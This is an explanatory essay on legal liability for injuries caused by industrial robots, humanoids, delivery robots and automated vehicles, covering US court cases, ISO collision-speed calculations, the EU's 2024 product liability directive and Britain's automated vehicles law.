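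His family said the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. The jury took two and a half hours to award them $10 million against Litton, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*.

Litton settled for less, without admitting negligence, and tried to recover the money from Ford. It said Ford had promised to train its workers on the system and to keep them out unless the lockout was on, and had done neither for Williams. The Michigan Court of Appeals rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987). It treated a manufacturer's duty not to sell a defective product as separate from an employer's duty to train and supervise its workers. The Michigan Supreme Court agreed in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989). Litton could have recovered from Ford only if Ford had expressly agreed to cover such losses, or if Litton had been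 liable purely for someone else's fault. The courts therefore did not have to decide whether Ford had broken its promises.

### Wanda Holbrook, 2015

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia Main, a car-parts factory in Michigan. Ventra's affiliate Flex-N-Gate had bought robots and hired an integrator, Prodomax, to turn them into an assembly line for trailer hitches. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), Judge Hala Jarbou of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan described the events that both sides considered most likely.

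The line had six enclosed zones. During production, the walls between them came partway down so that robots could pass parts across. A worker who wanted to enter a zone pressed a button at its door, which stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls to keep out robots from other zones. Once a green light came on, the worker opened the door and fitted a tagged lock that kept it from closing.

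On 7 July 2015, a robot in zone 150 reached over the wall for a hitch in zone 140 and got stuck. Holbrook entered zone 150 through its door but had to be in zone 140 to free the robot. She climbed over the lowered wall, which stood 37 inches (94 cm) above a platform, instead of walking round to zone 140's door, so zone 140 was still running.

Sensors there checked whether the fixtures were empty, and a part that shifted by 4 millimetres could register as missing. After Holbrook moved the stuck robot, the sensors apparently gave a false reading. A robot from zone 130 brought in another hitch and crushed her head. The robots in zone 140 then tried to weld the new part.

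Her husband sued the robot makers FANUC, Nachi and Lincoln Electric along with Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax, Courthouse News reported. One robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines were involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, and FANUC left by agreement in June 2021.

Jarbou ruled in September 2021 that the software coordinating the robots was a product or part of one, so Michigan's product liability law replaced any ordinary negligence claim about the programming. Flex-N-Gate had neither manufactured nor sold the line, so the product liability claims against it failed too, and the company avoided liability.

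The court let the product claims against Prodomax go ahead without deciding whether the line was defective. Prodomax argued that Holbrook had misused the line, but in Michigan misuse protects a manufacturer only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were there to stop people crossing between zones, which suggested that the company had foreseen the danger. Barring the use of such precautions as evidence would reward manufacturers for not thinking about how people might get hurt, though it may seem harsh to use a company's precaution against it.

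Within hours of Holbrook's death, a new program stopped all the zones involved whenever anyone opened one of their doors. Holbrook had opened the door to zone 150, so this would probably have saved her. The speed of the change suggests that a safer design was feasible, although stopping more robots for every fault reduces production.

Jarbou's view that the program was a product could matter for AI. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) called the decision a possible outlier, because courts had largely found that software was not a product. The ruling did not help Holbrook's husband, who had argued that the program wasn't a product, because Michigan caps damages in product cases unless the defendant was grossly negligent.

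### What AI control changes

The machines that killed Williams and Holbrook followed fixed programs. The robot from zone 130 placed a hitch because a sensor reading met a condition, and nothing in the program represented a person. Holbrook's lawyers could point to the rule they thought was wrong, and an engineer could change it the same day.

A humanoid that uses a trained model for many different jobs has no such list of rules. Mint describes traditional robots as "deterministic" and AI-driven humanoids as "probabilistic", meaning they act on statistical likelihoods. An integrator cannot check every movement in advance, and after an accident there may be no single instruction that caused it. Investigators need the sensor data and the exact version of the model, and they may have to rerun the situation many times to learn how often it goes wrong.

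AI could also have helped in both accidents. A camera system trained to recognise people might have detected Holbrook on the wrong side of the wall. Such a system can miss someone, though, so it works better alongside a door switch than in place of one.

### Why claims go to makers and integrators

The law generally protects employers from lawsuits by injured workers. The main exception is for intentional injury, which is much harder to prove than a missing lock or poor training.

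The result can seem odd because employers usually have the most control over training and daily supervision. Regulators found that Ventra was not using lockout when Holbrook entered the cell and fined the company $7,000, according to Food Manufacturing. Litton said Ford had let Williams in with the lockout off, but Ford owed nothing towards the settlement.

There is still a case for workers' compensation. Most injured workers have no defective product to sue over, and many could not prove negligence, so a guaranteed payment is worth a lot to them. However, a manufacturer may end up paying for an employer's carelessness. After *Williams*, a manufacturer selling to a Michigan factory had good reason to ask the buyer for a written promise of repayment, but a small integrator may lack the bargaining power to get one from a large carmaker.

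Some states let a jury assign part of the fault to an employer that the worker cannot sue. The manufacturer then pays less, but the worker may lose that part of the damages.

### Fences, locks and monitored distance

An interlock cuts a robot's power when someone opens the gate in its fence, but it doesn't help much if a person climbs over. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, jumped over a robot's fence instead of unhooking it, which would have shut off the robot. He accidentally activated the machine, and it crushed him. Posch writes that Urada's colleagues did not know how to turn it off. Light beams or floor scanners inside the fence can detect someone who has bypassed the gate.

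Locking the power off, known as lockout, is the main protection during maintenance, but some repairs need the robot to be powered on. Holbrook had to drive the stuck robot out of the way with a handheld control panel, so she could not have locked it out. However, the robots around it could have been off.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists four permitted ways for a robot to work in a space shared with people. The robot can stop while a person is present, move only when a person guides it by hand, adjust its speed to the person's distance, or keep moving within limits on contact force.

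Under a simple rule for monitoring distance, a robot's speed must not exceed its distance from a person divided by its stopping time. A robot that stops in half a second could approach someone standing still 1 metre away at up to 2 metres per second. If the person might walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, they could cover 0.75 metres before it stops. This leaves 0.25 metres for the robot and cuts its speed limit to 0.5 metres per second.

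### How fast a robot may touch someone

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. According to the Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, the limits draw on a University of Mainz study that measured when 100 people began to feel pain at 29 body areas. Pain usually starts well before injury, so the limits have a margin of safety, but the 100 volunteers may not represent frail or very young people.

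The specification treats the body part as a spring. Compressing a spring of stiffness k until it pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k) of energy. The model assumes that all the kinetic energy of the collision goes into the body part, as *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains. Setting the two energies equal gives

½μv² = F²/(2k)

and therefore a maximum speed of

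v = F/√(μk)

Here μ is the effective mass of the collision, which combines the body part's mass (m₁) with the robot's (m₂):

μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

For the chest, the published values are a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses a robot whose mass is 23.9 kilograms. The specification counts half the mass of the moving parts plus any load, or 11.95 kilograms for this robot with an empty gripper. The calculation is then

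μ = (40 × 11.95)/(40 + 11.95) ≈ 9.2 kg

v = 140/√(9.2 × 25,000) ≈ 0.29 m/s

At that speed the collision has about 0.4 joules of energy, compared with 600 for the warehouse robot described earlier.

The permitted speed depends on much more than the robot. A brief blow may be harder than a sustained squeeze. For the back of the hand, for example, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives limits of 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 after that. *Safe physical HRI* used a pressure limit for brief contact that comes to 240 newtons over 1 square centimetre of chest. The same arm could then have these speed limits:

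| Contact with the chest | Force limit | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Brief blow over 1 cm² | 240 N | 0.50 m/s |
| Sustained-force limit, as calculated above | 140 N | 0.29 m/s |
| Same limit, with the person against a wall | 140 N | 0.26 m/s |
| Same limit, with a 10 kg part in the gripper | 140 N | 0.24 m/s |
| Brief blow from an edge touching 0.1 cm² | 24 N | 0.05 m/s |

A person against the wall absorbs more of the energy because they cannot move back. The sharp edge cuts the limit to a tenth because it concentrates the force. An integrator who fits a different tool may therefore make a safe arm dangerous without changing its software. *Safe physical HRI* reports that the specification allows no moving contact with the head, so none of these speeds would be acceptable there.

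Engineers also disagree about how to calculate the robot's effective mass, which changes with its posture and direction of movement. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) found that assuming a constant mass generally gives lower speed limits than calculating it in more detail. The average limit for the chest was 1.55 metres per second, but simplified assumptions about mass and contact together appear to reduce it to 0.42 metres per second, about 27% of that speed. A factory has a commercial reason to prefer the detailed method. After an injury, a claimant's expert would check whether the mass estimate was right for the robot's posture at the moment of contact.

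Force limits can slow a robot even when nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that switch to force limits only when a person comes close. *Safe physical HRI* used this approach, with a reduced speed of 0.42 metres per second and a separation distance of 0.73 metres in which to slow down.

### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

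ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 for integrators. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reported that the 2025 edition incorporated the rules of ISO/TS 15066 and that American and Canadian versions were in progress.

The new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It divides robots into two classes and specifies a maximum-force test for the first, according to ANSI, the American standards body. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder who changed a speed or force setting could bypass the limits described above.

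The standard now refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", according to the equipment maker IDEC. The change matters because the arm alone is a poor guide to the danger, as the table of chest speeds shows. The new wording also makes it harder for an integrator to argue that it bought a "safe" robot and had nothing more to check.

### Humanoids and the danger of switching them off

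Most of these safeguards work by stopping the robot. A fixed arm can usually lock its brakes to hold still, but a balancing humanoid that loses power may fall on the person the emergency stop was meant to protect.

Suppose a 200-pound (91 kg) humanoid is 1.6 metres tall, with its weight spread evenly, and tips over like a plank. Its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, which releases

E = mgh = 91 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 710 joules

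That is more energy than the loaded warehouse robot had at 2 metres per second. The humanoid's head would reach the floor at about 6.9 metres per second (25 km/h). A person underneath would not absorb all the energy, but even a small fraction would far exceed the contact limit for the chest.

Neura Robotics, a German company, has designed its 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself. The fall still releases a lot of energy, but the robot is less likely to land on someone a metre away. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization is working on a stability standard, which it expects to publish by mid-2028. Until then, a court would have no dedicated international standard for judging how a company stops a balancing robot.

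Humanoids can also hurt people without falling. Mint mentions one that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Viral videos are poor evidence of how often this happens.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. In *Gruendel v. Figure AI*, he alleges that the company dismissed him in September 2025 for warning executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports his claim that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in a steel refrigerator door. He also claims that a safety plan he presented to potential investors was "gutted" in the month the company closed a funding round.

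Figure AI denies the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. He is suing over his dismissal, not over an injury, so a court could decide the case without finding that the robots are unsafe. His claims could matter more if a robot later hurt someone, because a written warning to executives would be evidence that the company knew of the danger. Such evidence can support a claim for failure to warn or for punitive damages.

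### Humanoids for work beside people

In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without the barrier that the company's earlier models required. The robot detects people nearby, can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, and gives visible and audible signals before it moves, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sitting is a sensible fallback because it lowers the robot's centre of mass, but the robot must still have enough power and control to do it.

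Agility's robots had worked more than 65,000 hours for customers, but the earlier models needed barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how safe the robots are beside people. Even if they had worked 65,000 hours beside people without a serious injury, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as one serious injury every 22,000 hours, or about two and a half years of continuous work by one robot.

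Removing the legs is a simpler solution. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which makes its robot much harder to tip over. Cobot's wheeled robots move at walking speed and have a limited grip. Legs are useful on stairs and rough ground, but on a flat factory floor they may add a risk of falls for little benefit.

### A robot at home with a remote operator

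A home has no integrator to analyse its hazards and no supervisor to enforce lockout, and it may have children in it. A product liability lawyer writes on Mondaq that 1X Technologies' home humanoid, NEO, does about 60 to 70% of its work on its own, and that a person in California wearing a virtual-reality headset does the rest.

Suppose such a robot spills boiling water on a dinner guest. If the operator was steering it carelessly, the guest has a negligence claim, and the operator's employer would normally have to pay. If the software was in control, the guest would have to show that the product was defective or that its maker failed to warn of its limits. The spill might also happen during the handover, for instance if the robot loosens its grip before the operator has taken control. The guest would then have a strong design defect claim, since the company decided how the handover works.

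If the same company makes the robot and employs the operator, it is the likely defendant in every version. The guest can plead both claims and use the robot's logs to find out whether the operator or the robot was in control. If a separate contractor employs the operator, each firm could blame the other. The owner could also share the fault, for example by ordering the robot to carry boiling water despite a warning in the manual.

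The Mondaq article argues that a robot that keeps learning after its sale has no fixed design for a court to examine. This is a problem for evidence but should not excuse the developer. Letting the robot change its behaviour in a customer's kitchen is itself a design choice, and a developer can keep a copy of each version.

A lawsuit over a delivery robot raises a similar question about remote supervision. In 2023 a Starship robot reversed into a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University and knocked her down, then reversed into her again while she was on the ground, according to the police account in *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (Carey, 2026). She is suing Starship, alleging that the robot was defective and carelessly operated and that the unnamed employee monitoring it negligently failed to control it. Starship blames her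 negligence, earlier injuries and a third party. Because she worked for the university, not Starship, workers' compensation does not stop her from suing the company. Arizona requires insurance for such robots only up to $10,000, which might not cover treatment for a broken hip.

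## The European Union's product liability rules from December 2026

All the lawsuits described so far are American. In the European Union (EU), new rules apply to products that companies first sell or put into use after 8 December 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985. It keeps strict liability and expressly covers software and AI. The EU's 27 member states must write the directive into their own laws, and injured people sue under the national version.

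Suppose a hotel in Berlin, the deployer, buys a delivery robot in February 2027 to carry meals to guests' rooms. The robot maker installed AI software from another company, the developer. In March a guest crouches in a corridor to pick up her key card. The software fails to recognise a crouching person, and the robot runs into her and breaks her wrist.

### Software as a product

The judge in *Holbrook* had to decide whether software was a product. In Europe, Article 4 of the directive settles this by defining software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server. The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, add that the provider of an AI system should count as a manufacturer. The guest can therefore claim against the developer as well as the robot maker.

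A digital service counts as a component if the robot can't do part of its job without it. A live map of the hotel's corridors might qualify. Human work doesn't count as a component, so if a remote operator had steered the robot into the guest, she would have to sue the operator's employer for negligence, unless the robot's design had also contributed. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but a robot maker that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's defects.

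### What makes the robot defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expectation standard resembles the American consumer test and depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect. Hotel guests are surely entitled to expect that a robot won't run into someone crouching in its path.

The court has to consider all the circumstances, including any use of the robot that the maker could reasonably foresee. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as lapses of concentration by people using machinery and the predictable behaviour of children. The court also has to consider other products that people will use with the robot, such as the hotel's lifts. A sticker telling guests to keep clear would not help the maker much, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective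 product safe.

Article 7 also covers robots that keep learning after their sale. Suppose the robot had learned over thousands of trips that people in corridors usually step aside, and had stopped slowing down for them. The maker could not escape liability by showing that nobody programmed this behaviour. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This largely answers the argument that a learning robot has no fixed design for a court to examine.

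A better robot on the market does not by itself prove that this one was defective, and neither does a later update.

### Which companies the guest can sue

Under Article 8, the robot maker is liable for the whole robot, including defective software that it installed. The developer is liable too, because its software made the robot defective. If the robot maker is outside the EU, the guest can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can sue the company that stored and shipped the robot. If no responsible company in the EU can be found, she can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month.

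The hotel is not on this list. A company that only uses a robot is not liable under the directive, even if it uses the robot carelessly. It can become liable by presenting itself as the manufacturer, and Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, warns deployers to be careful about putting their brand on other companies' AI products. Guests would probably take a hotel logo on the robot's side to mean that the hotel runs the robot, not that it made it. A hotel chain that replaced the maker's name with its own would run a bigger risk of liability.

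A company that builds robots for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. Cruise never sold its robotaxis but would have met this definition.

### Getting the evidence and proving the claim

The guest still has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. She cannot inspect the software herself, but if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the robot maker to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The maker may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form.

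The hotel may have some of the best evidence, such as corridor camera footage. In Germany, courts will also be able to order third parties to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If the hotel refused, the court would not presume that the robot was defective, because the robot maker was not the one withholding evidence.

Article 10 lets the court presume a defect or a causal link in several situations:

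| What the guest establishes | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It withholds the sensor log |
| The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | Defect | It cannot record its operation as the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use | Defect | It suddenly speeds up and veers into her |
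| The robot was defective and her injury is typical of the defect | Causal link | It cannot detect people near the floor, and it hits one |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The fault lies somewhere in a trained model |

The rule on excessive difficulty matters most for AI. According to the recitals, the guest would have to argue that proof is too difficult but would not have to explain how the model works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by replaying the sensor data to show that the robot was already braking when the guest stepped backwards into it.

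The disclosure rule would have helped the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case, because Tesla told them that crash data did not exist. Under the directive, a court that found during the case that Tesla had failed to disclose the data would presume that the car was defective.

### Defences, and how updates remove them

Article 11 lets a company avoid liability by proving certain facts. The developer, for example, would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the robot maker's instructions, such as an order to ignore anything below knee height.

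A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably appeared after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a connected digital service under its control. The recitals treat a product as under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. So if the robot could recognise crouching people in February and an update in early March removed that ability, the manufacturer is still liable.

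The "development risk" defence protects a company that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew, so a published experiment could defeat the defence. It would fail for a robot that doesn't detect a crouching person, because anyone can test for that defect. Where the defence does apply, a maker that can still update its robots in 2030 would probably have to keep up with research until then.

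The guest has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about her injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation generally ends ten years after the robot reached the market, unless she has already sued.

### When someone else was also at fault

Under Article 12, the robot maker and the developer are jointly and severally liable, so the guest can collect the full amount from either. If the developer is a small company, the robot maker may agree in advance not to seek repayment from it. Neither that agreement nor a disclaimer on the robot's screen can reduce what the guest receives.

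Article 13 allows a court to reduce her compensation for her own fault, for instance if she was blocking the robot for fun. The hotel's fault cannot reduce what the manufacturers owe her.

Tesla owed the victims of the Key Largo crash only a third of the compensatory damages. Under the directive, a court that blamed the crash partly on a defect in Autopilot would have held Tesla liable for all of the compensation. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of it from the driver under national law.

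### When the hotel has to pay

Suppose the manual forbids using the robot in crowded corridors, and the hotel sends it down a corridor full of wedding guests. The hotel is not liable under the directive, because it has not modified the robot. The guest can still sue the hotel under national law for negligence or for breach of its contract with her. In Germany the contract claim may be easier, because once she proves that the hotel broke a duty, the hotel has to show that it was not at fault.

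The robot maker may also be liable. Hotels are often crowded, so this misuse was easy to foresee, and a court could ask why the robot didn't slow down around so many people. If the robot was safe enough even for foreseeable misuse, the guest can sue only the hotel.

Suppose the hotel, without the robot maker's approval, pays a contractor to retrain the robot to move faster around people. Under Article 8, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard. The retraining appears to meet both conditions, so the hotel would be strictly liable for a defect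 introduced by the retraining.

Under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as a new product. This answers an objection the hotel's lawyers might raise, that "putting into service" means the first use of a product not yet placed on the market, and the robot maker had already sold this one. The hotel would have a better defence if it could prove that the injury came from a part the retraining did not affect, such as a loose wheel.

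The result could change if the robot maker had authorised the retraining, because the modification would then be within the maker's control. The hotel also should not become a manufacturer merely because the robot learns which corridors are busy. Under *Recital 128* (2024) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, such learning is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them.

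Finally, suppose the developer discovers the problem with crouching people in early March. The robot maker offers an update, but the hotel refuses it because installing it would interrupt deliveries over a busy weekend. The refusal is probably negligent, so the guest has a good claim against the hotel under national law.

According to the recitals, a maker is not liable for the lack of a safety update if it supplied one and the owner did not install it. This seems to protect the maker only from dangers that arise after the sale. The robot could not recognise a crouching person when the hotel bought it, so it was defective from the start and the maker remains liable. The maker would have a stronger defence if the hotel had refused an update against a new kind of cyberattack.

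### The start date and the late national laws

The new directive originally applied to products that reached the market after 9 December 2026, while the old directive covered those that reached it before that date. A robot that reached the market on 9 December would have fallen under neither. A correction published on 7 May 2026 fixed this by changing the new directive's wording to "after 8 December 2026".

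The rules that apply depend on when a product reached the market, not when the injury happened. A robot that reached the market in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2030, unless a company substantially modifies it in the meantime.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their national laws, and many seem likely to miss the deadline. In early November only Hungary and Croatia had finished, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Another 12 states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. This count appears to leave out Germany's new law, which the government published on 27 October.

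In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the EU deadline, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Outside the EU, Britain is only consulting on whether to treat software as a product, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

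Delays matter because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a state writes it into national law. A guest with the same injury in Dublin might have to rely on the old Irish rules, although Irish courts would have to interpret them in line with the directive as far as possible.

National versions of the directive differ. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulty of proof, which makes the rule easier for claimants to use. A manufacturer could argue that this breaks Article 3, which forbids stricter national rules except where the directive allows them.

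### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The directive covers compensation after an injury, whereas the AI Act sets safety duties that regulators enforce. The act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For high-risk systems, the act's requirements include risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the rules), according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The provider is responsible for most of this work. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

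*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Even then, the AI Act will leave most of the rules for a hotel robot to the Machinery Regulation. The omnibus moved machinery into a category exempt from almost all of the act's duties for high-risk systems. Instead, the European Commission must add similar requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

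The omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must reflect, which cover the design of the AI system and the provider's quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. The hotel may therefore have no specific European duty to assign someone to oversee a high-risk robot unless another law imposes one, though it would still owe its guests ordinary care under national law.

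Providers and deployers must also take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI. Read literally, the exemption for high-risk machinery removes this duty too. A hotel would then have to help its staff understand a less risky robot but not a high-risk one, which lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended.

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers must meet its health and safety requirements before they sell a machine, and an outside body must assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. The additional AI requirements may not take effect until August 2028.

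This delay could weaken the guest's claim. A court presumes that a robot was defective if it breached a mandatory safety rule, but the guest cannot rely on a rule that did not apply to the robot. She would have to use the general machinery requirements or another presumption.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

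It would have added little to the guest's case against the robot maker, because the product directive gives her similar help. It would have been more useful against the hotel, whose carelessness she has to prove under ordinary national rules.

According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Parliament debated the withdrawal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

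Van Sparrentak's comparison is a weak argument for reviving this proposal, since the product directive already treats injuries caused by software much like those caused by a charger. Kokalari's reply does not help an injured guest, because the AI Act does not provide compensation. A better argument is that EU law still gives people no special help when they sue a careless deployer.

Since 30 September 2026, anyone harmed by an AI system in Italy has been able to seek disclosure of evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly, Mondaq reports. If other member states adopt different rules, a hotel chain could face a different kind of claim in each country. A European directive would have reduced those differences.

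### Objections from companies and injured people

Companies object most strongly to the presumptions. Jones Day, which advises businesses, warns that makers of complex products will have to prove in court that their products are safe before the claimant has proved a defect. This overstates the change, because the claimant still has to show that a defect is likely or prove a specific fact, such as an obvious malfunction. The maker can also investigate the accident far more cheaply than the claimant, because it has the sensor logs and engineers who understand them.

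Jones Day's objection to the directive's vague wording is stronger. The directive does not define "plausibility", "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulties", so courts in different countries could reach different results for identical accidents. The EU's Court of Justice can settle what these terms mean when national courts refer questions to it, but this may take years.

Manufacturers also worry about trade secrets, and Jones Day considers the Dutch safeguards too weak. Judges can restrict access to confidential material, and the new German law adds a review by an expert. Expert review seems a reasonable compromise for source code or a trained model, because a claimant's lawyers could rarely interpret either without an expert.

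The development risk defence is hard for injured people to accept because it leaves them to bear the losses from a danger that nobody could have discovered. Finland's draft law omits it. According to Jones Day, Sweden and Germany planned to keep it, arguing that it makes insurance prices more predictable and preserves the incentive to innovate. The defence may matter less for robots that receive regular updates, because their makers have longer to discover a defect.

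Strict liability also does little for an injured person if the manufacturer is bankrupt. The directive does not require robot makers to carry insurance, and it lets states set up compensation schemes but does not require them to. Joint liability reduces the risk that the guest goes uncompensated, because she can also claim from the developer or an importer. If those companies cannot pay either, she may have to sue the hotel and prove that it was careless.

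## Britain's law on automated vehicles

Britain plans to name the parties responsible for a self-driving car before it allows the car on the road. In the United States and the EU, courts usually work out who was responsible after someone has been hurt. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out who is responsible for the driving. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires an insurer to pay the victim first and then lets it recover the money from whoever was liable. Most of the 2024 act is not yet in force.

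### Three roles

The government may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally, in stated places and conditions, without a person watching the road. Tesla's Autopilot would not qualify, because its driver has to keep watching. The act aims for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average human driver used in Waymo's crash comparisons.

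Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with a good reputation and sound finances that is responsible for keeping the car safe and legal. This would usually be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software, though the act doesn't require it to be either. If nobody on board can take over, the journey also needs a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems. Cruise's remote contractors did part of this job in San Francisco. A robotaxi company that writes its own software could hold both roles.

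In other authorised cars, the person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the system drives.

| | Responsible for | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised entity | Keeping the car safe and legal | Orders to correct faults or compensate road users, fines, loss of authorisation |
| Licensed operator | Dealing with problems on journeys without a user-in-charge | The same orders and fines, loss of licence |
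| User-in-charge | Being fit to drive and taking over when the car asks | Prosecution as a driver when the immunity does not apply |

The government can fine the authorised entity or issue orders to it whenever the car does something that would be a traffic offence if a person were driving. The entity is exempt from both if a failure by the licensed operator was the only cause. The government can also suspend an authorisation, and can do so immediately if the danger is urgent. One authorisation may cover every car of a type.

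### Hiding a danger from the government

The act's heaviest penalties for these companies are for giving the government false or misleading safety information, or withholding information that the rules require. Both offences carry up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

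A company can't go to prison, so the act extends the five-year offence to the person the company nominated as responsible for the information and to senior managers who consented to the offence. These people could apparently face the 14-year offence too, because it applies to anyone who has committed the five-year one. The company and the nominated person each have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable precautions.

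If British rules had required Cruise's crash reports, leaving out the dragging would probably have been the five-year offence. The 14-year offence would not have applied, because the pedestrian was hurt before the company reported the crash. It would fit a company that hid one dragging and whose vehicle then dragged someone else.

The act does not make the authorised entity guilty of a crime merely because its car killed someone. Prosecutors would have to prove an information offence or use general law, such as corporate manslaughter.

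### The limits of the driver's immunity

A user-in-charge does not commit an offence if the system drives illegally, for example by speeding. This immunity does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so police could still arrest someone for being drunk behind the wheel. It also excludes unpaid tolls, and illegal parking if the person leaves the car. Someone who tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised area also loses the immunity.

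It is a separate offence to use an automated car if its dangerous state would be obvious to a careful user. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

### A collision with a cyclist

Imagine it is 2028 and the whole 2024 act is in force. A woman is reading in the driver's seat while her car drives itself through Leeds at 30 mph (48 km/h) after dark. The car fails to detect a cyclist without lights, hits him and breaks his leg. His losses come to £100,000.

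The cyclist claims from the car's insurer under the 2018 act. He has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. If a court holds him 20% responsible because he was riding without lights, the insurer pays £80,000.

The owner could also claim if she were injured. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* confirms that the injured party can be the car's own driver. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* contrasts this with traditional motor insurance, which depends on a driver's fault.

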